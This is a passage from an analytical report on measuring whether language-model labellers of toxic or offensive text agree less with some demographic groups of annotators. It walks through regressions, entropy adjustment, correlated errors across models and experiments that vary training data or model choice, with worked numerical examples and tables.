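Adding the confounders raised the regression's pseudo-R² from 0.015 to 0.213. Pseudo-R² measures how much better a regression predicts than one that ignores every factor, with 0 meaning no better. The increase was similar for Gemini (0.010 to 0.166) and Solar (0.016 to 0.288). Demographics account for less than 0.015, because that figure includes differences between the datasets. But the increase is again partly arithmetic, because difficulty and sensitivity come from the same labels that the model has to match.

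A low pseudo-R² also doesn't mean that a gap is harmless. Suppose a model agrees with 60% of the labels from most people but only 40% from a group that contributed 5% of the labels. Group membership explains less than 1% of the variation in agreement despite the 20-point gap, because the group is small.

### Which gaps survived

Before running the regressions, Alipour and colleagues correlated each model's labels with the average label of each group. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

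| Dataset | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.80 | 0.72 | – | – | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| NLPositionality | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| POPQUORN | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.48 | – | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

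They tested the differences with Steiger's Z test, which compares two correlations that share a variable (here, the model's labels), and corrected for the number of comparisons. They also resampled the data 1,000 times. In these tests, only the gap between White and Black annotators was consistent across all five datasets. The gap also appeared when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on two of the datasets.

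The other early findings didn't hold up as well. Correlations were higher with women in four datasets and with men in the fifth, and in POPQUORN the direction changed from one resample to another. The slight lead for Asian Americans that Santy and colleagues reported didn't appear here. Correlations with Asian and White annotators were nearly the same in NLPositionality, and those with White annotators were higher in the three other datasets that include both groups.

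Group size could explain some of the gap between Black and White annotators. In POPQUORN, the drop from 0.67 to 0.42 is almost exactly what the earlier calculation for this dataset predicts from the difference in the number of ratings alone. But group size can't be the full explanation, because Hispanic annotators were under 7% of the Social Bias Inference Corpus, and GPT-4o mini's correlation with them was slightly higher than with White annotators.

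The regressions are better evidence on this point because they use individual labels. The table converts their coefficients into percentage points, for cases in which the model would agree with a White annotator 60% of the time.

| Model | Black minus White, before adjustment | Black minus White, after | Asian minus White, before | Asian minus White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −1.7 | −2.9 | −4.3 | −3.1 |
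| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.8 | −0.6 (not significant) | −4.5 | −2.5 |
| Solar 10.7B | −1.8 | −4.3 | −5.3 | −3.6 |

After adjustment, agreement with Black annotators is still lower for two of the three models, and the gap is larger than before. Agreement with Asian annotators is still lower for all three, but the gap is smaller. The adjusted gender gap for GPT-4o mini is about 1 point and favours men, although the correlations mostly favour women.

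Three features of the regressions make the adjusted gaps less reliable. About 91% of the labels come from Measuring Hate Speech and the Social Bias Inference Corpus. Each regression also estimates a single gap for all five datasets, so it can't show that the adjusted gap has the same direction in each. Black annotators make up 4.1% of the Social Bias Inference Corpus. If that is a share of people, they are about 11 of its 280 annotators, and a few unusually strict or lenient individuals could change the result.

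The measure of agreement within the group may also exaggerate the gap. If the group's average includes the annotator's own label, the only Black annotator on a text agrees perfectly with the group by definition. The regression would then predict more agreement between the model and that annotator than there is, and the shortfall would appear as an effect of ethnicity. This could be why the gap grew after adjustment.

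Newer models show a similar racial pattern. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models with annotators who rated the offensiveness of comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets. It scored how closely the full distributions of ratings matched, with 1 being a perfect match. Models matched White annotators more closely than Black annotators, by an average of 0.089 without instruction tuning (fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions) and 0.047 with it. The smaller gap is equivalent to moving 19% of the ratings by one point on a five-point scale. Average gender gaps were below 0.01.

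They also checked their comparisons with methods that a difference in the number of annotators shouldn't distort, so group size is a less likely explanation. But two of their three tasks use POPQUORN, so most of the new evidence is about models rather than people.

Most of these studies recruited Americans, but *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with people from several world regions. On three of its datasets, models aligned least with men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. On a fourth, the groups that models aligned with most differed from model to model.

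### When adjustment hides a real disparity

Adjusting for entropy assumes that annotators disagree because a text is hard. They may instead disagree because one group sees something that the others miss. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) reviews research showing that people tend to rate attacks on their own group as more toxic, as LGBTQ annotators did with homophobic content.

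Suppose 1,000 posts are about group B, and the model labels all of them "not abusive". Annotators from group A always agree with it, while those from group B call 40% of the posts they see abusive. Each post has five labels. For 500 posts, all five come from group A, and for the other 500, four come from A and one from B. The model agrees with A 100% of the time and with B 60% of the time, a real gap of 40 points.

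The annotator from B dissented on 200 posts, which have an entropy of 0.72. The other 800 posts have an entropy of 0. An auditor who compares the groups at each level of entropy gets this:

| Posts | Share of all labels | Agreement with A | Agreement with B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy 0 | 80% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Entropy 0.72 | 20% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

Weighting the gaps by the share of labels gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 100 = 20 points, so the adjustment removes half the real disparity. Posts that only A labelled look easy because no annotator from B was there to disagree. If every post had one annotator from B, 40% of the labels would be on disputed posts and the adjusted gap would be the full 40 points. An auditor who discarded disputed posts as unreliable would find no gap in either case.

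One remedy is to measure disagreement within groups. Suppose five people from group A and five from group B label two posts. On the first, everyone in A says "not abusive" and everyone in B says "abusive". On the second, three people in A and two in B say "not abusive", and the rest say "abusive". Both posts have an overall entropy of 1 bit, but the average entropy within groups is 0 for the first and 0.97 for the second. Only the second is difficult in the sense that justifies an adjustment. This method needs several annotators from each group on every text, because disagreement within a group can't be measured from one person's label.

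The auditor faces a similar choice about whether to adjust for strictness. On average, POPQUORN's Black annotators rated comments more offensive than its White annotators did. If the recruits happened to be unusually strict, the auditor should adjust for it. If Black Americans in general find such comments more offensive, strictness is part of the difference the audit is meant to measure, and adjusting for it would remove that difference. Recruiting a second sample from the same group would help distinguish these explanations. Until then, the auditor should publish the gap with and without adjustment.

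Leaving out entropy hardly changed Brown and colleagues' demographic results, so over-adjustment probably didn't hide much in their data.

### Individuals and group averages

Even a real group difference poorly predicts how one person will label a text. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average is the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski and colleagues tested how much group membership adds once a classifier has learned from a person's own labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans, each of whom gave at least 20.

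Their baseline classifier had a separate output layer for each annotator. A second version added layers shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, a third version had the same shared layers but assigned people to groups at random. They scored each version with macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives "toxic" and "not toxic" equal weight. For men, the score was 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random ones. For women, it was 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. None of the differences between versions was statistically significant for any group.

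However, predicting one person's label is a different task from measuring a group's average. Suppose 30% of group A and 35% of group B would call a certain kind of post abusive. The best guess for anyone in either group is "not abusive", so knowing someone's group doesn't improve the guess. But over 100,000 labels from each group, B would give 5,000 more "abusive" labels. Orlikowski and colleagues also expected groups to matter more for texts about those groups, but their broad sample of comments didn't single out such texts.

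A later experiment by some of the same researchers supports the finding about individuals. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict each annotator's labels in five datasets, with 147,648 labels from 2,614 people. The input was either the text alone or the text with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an anonymous code for the annotator, or both.

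For new texts labelled by familiar annotators, demographics helped, but the code helped much more, and adding demographics to it made almost no further difference. For annotators absent from the training data, demographics gave almost no benefit. The gains from demographics among familiar annotators came mostly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, so the model had apparently used the traits to recognise individuals rather than to learn how groups label texts.

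A gap between small groups may therefore come from a few annotators. Removing one annotator at a time shows whether the gap depends on any one of them. The auditor can also run Movva and colleagues' shuffling test, which shuffles group labels among annotators while keeping each person's annotations together. Shuffling group labels across individual annotations would ignore each person's habits and make the range of gaps expected by chance too narrow.

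### Do disputed texts point to the training?

Adjusting a regression for entropy assumes that disputed texts are hard for any model. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, argue that these texts look hard because developers train models on a single label per text. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify texts using the aggregated labels of three offensive-language datasets, and recorded its confidence, meaning the average probability it gave to the correct label during training. Confidence rose with annotator agreement, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.45. Earlier researchers had taken low confidence as a sign of mislabelled data.

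Anand and colleagues then trained a second kind of classifier, DisCo, on each annotator's own labels. On texts where the first classifier's confidence was below 0.5, DisCo was more confident about labels that disagreed with the majority than about labels that matched it. Anand and colleagues conclude that dissenting labels carry information that is lost in aggregation. Some aggregated labels were plainly wrong. For example, a homophobic post telling its target to burn in hell was labeled "supportive".

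The text selection weakens this argument. Two of the datasets have only two labels, so a confidence below 0.5 in the majority label means the first classifier already gave the minority label more than half the probability on average. A second classifier trained on the same texts would probably lean the same way, even without learning anything about individual annotators. Across all texts, DisCo was still less confident about minority labels than about majority ones. Its overall F1 was the same as the first classifier's on one dataset, slightly lower on another (0.78 against 0.80) and higher on the third (0.75 against 0.68).

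Anand and colleagues didn't test whether training on individual labels narrows demographic gaps, but they suggest testing it with Measuring Hate Speech, which records the backgrounds of both annotators and targets. Their case for individual labels is strongest where a minority label comes consistently from one group, because a majority vote would remove that group's view from the training data. If an auditor found low agreement with that group on such texts, adjusting for entropy would attribute an effect of training to the texts.

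## What agreement between models does and does not show

Anand and colleagues' warning about majority labels applies to several models at once. If several developers train on majority labels, or on largely the same web text, all their models may miss the same group's view. An auditor who runs those models on one dataset will see the same gap each time, but would also see it if the dataset's annotators were unusual.

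Brown and colleagues found similar gaps across three models, which is good evidence that switching among those models wouldn't help. It is weaker evidence that most gaps come from the evaluation dataset, because the models could share a bias. If the dataset's recruits were unusual, the forum's own readers may not experience the gap at all, but if all three models learned to treat a dialect as hostile, they will do so on the forum too.

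### Two explanations for one pattern

Suppose every available model labels any post containing a certain dialect word toxic. Annotators from group A don't know the word and also label those posts toxic, while annotators from group B know it is harmless and label them non-toxic. On all other posts, the models agree with each group 80% of the time. If a fifth of the posts in a dataset contain the word, agreement with A is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 100% = 84%, and agreement with B is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 0% = 64%. If none do, agreement is 80% with both.

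Every model shows a gap of 20 points on one dataset and zero on the other, so an analysis of variance would attribute all of the variation to the dataset. But the models have learned something false about the word, and a model that had learned the word's real meaning would reverse the gap.

The two explanations make different predictions about some tests and the same prediction about others:

| Test | If the dataset's annotators are unusual | If the models share a bias |
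|---|---|---|
| New recruits from the same groups label the same texts | The gap changes | The gap stays |
| The same models label similar texts from another source, with other annotators | The gap changes | The gap stays |
| A model with very different training text labels the same dataset | The gap stays | The gap shrinks or reverses |
| Another mainstream model labels the same dataset | The gap stays | The gap stays |

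Adding another mainstream model is the easiest of these tests, but it can't distinguish between the explanations. The other tests give stronger evidence for the gap between White and Black annotators, since Alipour and colleagues found it in five datasets with different annotators. A shared bias is therefore a more likely explanation for this gap than for most.

### How often models make the same mistakes

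Models often make the same mistakes, so they may also share a bias. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, mostly using their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong on the Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

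The comparison with chance exaggerates the effect somewhat, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If the three wrong answers attracted 60%, 20% and 20% of those who erred, two independent guessers would match 44% of the time. Tempting answers can't easily explain why models from the same company matched more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data. More accurate models also matched more often, even across companies. Leading models may be converging, or the questions they still get wrong may just be the hardest and the mislabelled ones. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company has publicly described a link between them. An auditor therefore can't assume that models from different companies are independent.

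Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own. The errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. But every model's error is measured against the same human rating, so a mistake in that rating affects them all. If the person was too harsh on one applicant, every model looks too generous. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models', the measured errors would correlate at 0.5 even if the models' own errors were independent. This problem also matters for demographic gaps.

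The same difficulty affects studies closer to contested text. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared models with experts on which of two counterspeech replies (replies that push back against hate speech) was better. Agreement was measured with kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OLMo 2 32B averaged 0.390 with 11 other models and 0.107 with the experts. When the models scored each reply separately, the average between models fell to 0.118, partly because many models gave every reply the same score.

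Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text. For the most confident errors made by one decision model, Jev, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the error, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. On all seven sets of graded ratings, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch note that this pattern could come from errors in the labels or from human raters following conventions that were not in the instructions.

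### Nine judges with two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used more reliable human labels, with 100 people judging each item. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 1,000 items. A model's label counted as an error if it differed from the human majority's. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

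The design-effect formula, which earlier gave the effective number of labels, also gives the effective number of judges:

effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. This panel of nine is equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Twenty judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to 2.37, and no number of them could be equivalent to more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

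Kohli also compared the panel's majority vote with its best member on four tests:

| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the main task) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (the same task on other sentences) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (which of two explanations fits) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (which of two answers is better) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The comparison slightly favors the best single judge, because identifying it requires the correct answers, and a user who has to choose in advance won't always pick it. But nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have scored about 94% on the main task, while the panel scored 72%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

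Models from different developers were only slightly less correlated than models from the same one, averaging 0.389 compared with about 0.44. The most correlated pair, Claude and Gemini at 0.60, came from different developers. Ambiguous items weren't the main reason for the correlation, since the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

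Some of the shared error may come from the prompt's wording. When all nine models were wrong, about half of the mistakes came from answering "contradiction" too readily. The prompt used that technical term, while crowd workers often see plainer phrases such as "definitely not true". Rewording the prompt hardly changed the correlation, but the variants appear to have kept the technical labels.

If the errors of Brown and colleagues' three models were as correlated as these, the three would count as about 1.7 independent models. Averaging them could also create false confidence. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of 12 evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their verdicts reduces random noise to 29% of one evaluator's, but reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. The average therefore looks much more precise than one evaluator's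 verdict but is almost as biased.

### From correlated errors to demographic gaps

All of these tests concern accuracy, and models can make the same mistakes without sharing a demographic gap. Suppose two models each mislabel the same 10 of 100 posts by group A and the same 10 of 100 by group B. Their errors correlate perfectly, but neither model has a gap. Now suppose each model mislabels 5 of A's posts and 15 of B's, and the two models' errors are independent within each group. Both models have the same 10-point gap, but their errors correlate at only about 0.03. Error correlation therefore doesn't show whether models share a gap, so an auditor has to measure the gap in each model.

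Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found some evidence that when decision-makers' systems shared training data, their outcomes became more alike, though generally more for individuals than for groups. The same people tended to lose out repeatedly, but their group did not necessarily do so to the same extent.

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) studies differences between countries, which are closer to demographic gaps. Six models answered 60 survey questions as randomly chosen people from each of 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared the share of simulated people choosing each answer with the share in real surveys. Of the variation in error, 58% was common to all six models. About two-thirds of that common part was the same in every country, so subtracting one country's figure from another's removes it. For example, if all six models overstate support for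 a policy by 10 points in every country, the difference they show between Kenya and Japan is still right.

The rest of the shared error, 21% of the total, varied by country, so it doesn't cancel when two countries are compared. It would show up as a difference between countries that appears in several models' output but not among real people. Agreement between models was more informative about differences than about single countries, but still unreliable. Zerhoudi kept the 80% of comparisons on which the models disagreed least and set aside those too uncertain to judge. Of the comparisons that remained, 54.8% were wrong by more than 10 percentage points, down from 63.7% for all comparisons.

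Human data revealed errors that the models' agreement had hidden. Zerhoudi used data from seven countries to estimate the error the models shared on each question, then subtracted it from their figures for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points, but the models disagreed exactly as much as before because each received the same correction. An auditor could try something similar with a few groups that already have labels, although errors specific to the unlabeled group would remain.

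Models also don't share every bias. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten models from nine companies, released between April 2025 and June 2026, on assigning a gender to stereotyped phrases and on moral dilemmas. Gender bias was common, but its size and direction varied widely, with some models behaving in opposite ways, so whatever the models had in common did not give them all the same gender bias.

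### Young men from Sub-Saharan Africa

*The Ghost Annotator* makes one of the strongest claims of a shared demographic bias. The researchers tested two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and report that all four were consistently most distant from men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa. Because the models came from two companies and varied in size, the researchers suggest the cause is pretraining text that under-represents these men's views of what is offensive.

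The researchers have a model give a probability to each possible rating of a text, then score how far those probabilities are from each annotator's rating. They summarize each annotator's scores by their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They compute the same percentiles for the model, using only texts where its rating matched no annotator's, and call this profile the "ghost annotator". Finally, they find the quarter of annotators whose profiles are most similar to the ghost's and calculate what share of each demographic group falls in that quarter. If group made no difference, the share would be about 25% for each group.

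The study uses four datasets, but all the annotators in the demographic analysis come from one of them, a set of offensiveness ratings by people from several world regions. The other three supplied only alternative profiles for the models. With those profiles, between 21.3% and 21.8% of the young men from Sub-Saharan Africa were in the nearest quarter, compared with 28% to 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

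There were 169 of these men, so about 36 or 37 were in the nearest quarter, compared with the 42 expected by chance. The standard error of a share in a group that size is 3.3 percentage points, so the shortfall is about one standard error. The researchers also compared ten groups. If all ten were roughly this size, chance alone would typically put the lowest share about 5 points below 25%, which is a larger shortfall than this one.

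The researchers were impressed by how closely the four models' figures matched, but the match may be a product of the calculation. Every published share corresponds to a whole number of people when a model's profile comes from the same dataset as the annotators, but to quarters of a person when it comes from another dataset, as if each figure were an average over four sets of rankings. If the researchers averaged over the four models, the figures would be similar even if the models differed.

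The figures vary much more for the annotators' own dataset, where the averaging doesn't seem to apply. The nearest quarter included 22 of the 169 men (13%) for Llama 3.2 1B and 46 (27%) for Llama 3.1 8B. The low count for the 1B model is hard to attribute to chance, but it comes from one small model, and the larger Llama was slightly closer to these men than chance would predict.

The profiles also lose most of the information about disagreement. Two people who object to different posts can have the same three scores. *The Ghost Annotator* compares profiles by cosine similarity, which ignores their size, so an annotator with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 counts as identical to one with 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, whose ratings are twice as far from the model's. The paper is therefore weak evidence that models are distant from young African men, and weaker evidence about the cause.

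Other evidence still makes it plausible that the bias comes from pretraining text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters that developers use to remove harmful text. The filters removed harmful documents but also reduced the representation of vulnerable groups. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that open pretraining collections contain little African American English and often misrepresent it. Developers who start from the same web pages and use similar filters could give their models the same blind spots without copying one another.

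### Changing the training and keeping the test

The direct way to test whether the evaluation dataset alone explains a demographic gap is to change a model's training text and keep everything else the same, including the dataset. If the gap changes, the dataset can't be the whole explanation.

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) is the closest experiment on contested text. The researchers continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on politically partisan text, then fine-tuned the resulting versions to detect hate speech. Versions with different political leanings gave very different results on hate speech against different identities, which is evidence that pretraining text can change how a model labels abuse of particular groups. But the researchers chose strongly slanted text, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary differences between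 developers' pretraining data matter as much.

An experiment of this kind also needs a control for the amount of text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence containing a gendered word, which made the training text about 59% larger. The control model was trained with the same number of extra sentences, copied at random. The balanced text clearly curbed the growth of bias during training, while the random copies reduced it only slightly, so the effect came mostly from the content. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a more targeted method, which edits existing pretraining documents, for example by swapping the pronouns in documents that mention certain professions. Neither experiment measured agreement with annotators, but the same method could test for a demographic gap.

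Chance variation between training runs makes it hard to attribute differences in bias to the training text. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining text and found broadly similar patterns of stereotyping. They also compared ten smaller models that differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and other random choices in training. On one stereotype benchmark, those ten models' overall scores varied by up to 3.94 percentage points, and their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by up to 19.44. Keeping only the top tenth of documents ranked by a quality filter raised the overall score by 3.70 points for one text collection and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Both changes are within the range that seeds alone produced, although the models were of different sizes. An experiment looking for a gap of 5 points would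 need several runs for each version of the text.

The similarity among the 25 models also fits both explanations. The choice of training text may matter little, or all 25 collections may contain much the same English web text. We could distinguish between these only by testing a model trained on quite different text.

Varying fine-tuning takes much less compute than varying pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination. It then tested whether the 12 models' scores on 32 cognitive biases grouped by base model or by fine-tuning data. The silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they are clearly separate, was 0.104 for grouping by base model and 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data. The base model therefore mattered more, but the groups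 overlapped heavily. The two base models also differ in architecture, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of their pretraining text. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

An auditor with open models could use this design to study a demographic gap by having all four combinations of base model and fine-tuning data label the same dataset. If both versions of one base model have a gap of 5 points and both versions of the other have a gap of 1, the gap depends on the base model. If the gap instead changes with the fine-tuning data, the developers' examples or feedback are the more likely source. If all four have a gap of 5 points, the experiment doesn't answer the original question, because both base models may have learned the same bias. The auditor would then need new annotators from the same groups, or a base model with very different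 training text.

### Looking for shared error inside the models

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) try to detect shared mistakes without human labels. They gave 15 open-weight models true and false claims and studied cases in which two models accepted the same false one. Their simplest check pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check misses the error.

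They also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Two models accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time with written answers and 9.1% with probes. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were as correlated as those of the written answers. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

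Finally, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those that both models accepted. They measured the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen false claim above a randomly chosen true one, where random guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.82 on the kind of data it had trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on unfamiliar datasets.

These methods depend on claims that are true or false and would be hard to adapt to toxicity. An auditor could ask models whether a post is toxic and then whether it is acceptable, and would catch models that answer yes to both. A model that consistently applied group A's standard would pass that check. To train a detector for that slant, the auditor would first need labels from group B.

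## Changing the model, the prompt or the labels

Labels from group B can confirm a gap but don't close it. An organisation that wants to close it will usually start with the cheapest change, trying another model, then another prompt, and only then new labels. If it needs only totals, such as the share of toxic posts from each group of authors, it can also keep the model and correct its figures with a human-checked sample.

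### Another model

A more accurate model can leave the accuracy gap between two groups unchanged. Suppose the members of group A all agree on how to label 100 posts, and so do the members of group B, but the two groups disagree about 20 of the posts. A model that answers yes or no matches exactly one group on each of those 20 posts. On the other 80, it matches both groups or neither, so matching both on more of them doesn't change the gap.

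| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on the 80 undisputed posts | 15 | 5 |
| Disputed posts where the model sides with A | 14 | 14 |
| Disputed posts where the model sides with B | 6 | 6 |
| Agreement with A | 79% | 89% |
| Agreement with B | 71% | 81% |
| Gap | 8 points | 8 points |

Model Y makes a third as many mistakes, which raises agreement with both groups equally. Only the disputed posts affect the gap, so a new model narrows it only by matching B's labels more often on those posts, which lowers agreement with A. If model Y matched each group on ten disputed posts, its agreement would be 85% with both. Models that share a bias will match the same group on the same posts, so switching between them changes little.

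Some models do differ on such posts. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven systems more than 1.3 million invented sentences and compared their hate speech scores, which run from 0 to 1. Most of the sentences combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups of people, a stock hostile phrase and sometimes a call to action. Every group appeared with the same phrases, so a difference between two groups' average scores comes from the group's name alone. Subtracting the published averages for two of the groups gives a gap for each of six systems:

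| System | Hostile sentences about Christians | Hostile sentences about "woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| Google Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Mistral moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |

All six scored hostility towards Christians higher, but the difference is almost 15 times as large for OpenAI's service as for Mistral's. Part of this contrast is a ceiling effect, because Mistral's service scored nearly everything close to 1. The scores also don't measure the share of posts deleted. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that OpenAI's service flags a sentence above about 0.40 and Mistral's above 0.629, so the two services can treat the same score differently.

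The systems disagreed even more about positive sentences. For positive sentences about "alt-right members", Mistral's service gave an average score of 0.957 and GPT-4o gave 0.000. When a positive sentence contained a racial slur against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored it between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's service scored it between 0.018 and 0.142. A forum whose members use a reclaimed slur among themselves would therefore lose far more posts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet than with OpenAI's service.

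This evidence comes from 2024 systems and template sentences, and the groups are the targets of the speech. The forum's plan concerns authors, so *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) offers closer evidence. It examines how a speaker's linguistic identity affects hate speech verdicts, and found that the share of verdicts that flipped varied with the speaker's ethnicity. Larger models were more robust, so a bigger model may help with this problem.

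The best evidence that the choice of model affects agreement with annotators is the *AltRA-Test* result on DICES-350, where four models passed with all annotators pooled but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The test draws three human ratings for each conversation and computes their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha), then replaces one of the three with the model's rating and computes agreement again. It repeats this 300 times on resampled conversations. A model passes if, in at least 95% of the rounds, the replacement lowers alpha by no more than a tenth of the human panel's disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha. DICES annotators have an alpha of 0.20, so the model may lower it by up to 0.08.

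Run separately on 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, the test failed Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra only among the 22 Latinx annotators. GPT-5.6 Luna failed there and in two other groups. These failures are weaker evidence of bias than they look, for several reasons:

- A model fails when the data can't rule out too large a loss, which is different from showing one. All the failures were narrow.
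- The permitted loss shrinks as a group's members agree more. Latinx annotators had the highest alpha (0.25), which allows a loss of 0.075, while White annotators had the lowest (0.14), which allows 0.086.
- Each model had 13 chances to fail.
- The test resamples conversations and not people, so it can't show whether another 22 Latinx annotators would give the same result.

The pooled test has the opposite weakness. In simulations with a larger and a smaller group of annotators, a model that followed the larger group often passed, while one that faithfully followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. A buyer who chose a model by its pooled result could therefore choose one that follows group B poorly. Passing on one dataset also doesn't mean a model will pass on another. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings with a prompt that asked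 for step-by-step reasoning. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on the persuasiveness of arguments.

### Searching for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap

Lawyers and computer scientists have made a general case for comparing many models before choosing one. Under US disparate impact doctrine, a firm can justify a policy that has unequal effects, but a plaintiff can respond by identifying an alternative that would serve the firm equally well with less disparity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains why predictive models often have such alternatives. Suppose one model mislabels 4 of 100 posts by group A and 16 of 100 by group B, while another mislabels 10 of 100 from each group. Both are 90% accurate, but the gap in error rates is 12 percentage points for the first and zero for the second.

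*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that equally good models with different disparities almost always exist, so firms should have to look for them before using a model in employment, housing or credit. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats the question of how long to look as a stopping problem, in which a firm keeps training models as long as it can expect the next one to reduce the disparity by enough.

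A firm that trains its own small models can produce hundreds of candidates this way. The forum rents a language model, so it can choose from perhaps a dozen, which make some of the same mistakes. The best candidate may also just be lucky. If 20 models had the same true gap, and each measured gap had an independent standard error of 2 points, the best model would appear about 3.7 points better than the average by chance alone. The auditor should therefore measure the chosen model's gap again on posts that weren't used to choose it.

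Whether a model meets the condition of equal accuracy also depends on the labels. If annotators labeled too many harmless posts in African American English as offensive, a model that corrected this mistake would be less accurate against their labels. A search restricted to equally accurate models would then discard it.

### When the model changes the conclusion

Switching models can also change what a study concludes about groups. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 2,361 hypotheses using 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 annotation tasks. Each hypothesis was that a label is more common in one of two sets of texts, such as those by male and female authors. They ran every test with human labels and again with each model's labels, and counted an error when the conclusions differed.

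| Model | Finds a difference that the human labels don't show | Misses a difference that they do show | Reverses its direction | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |

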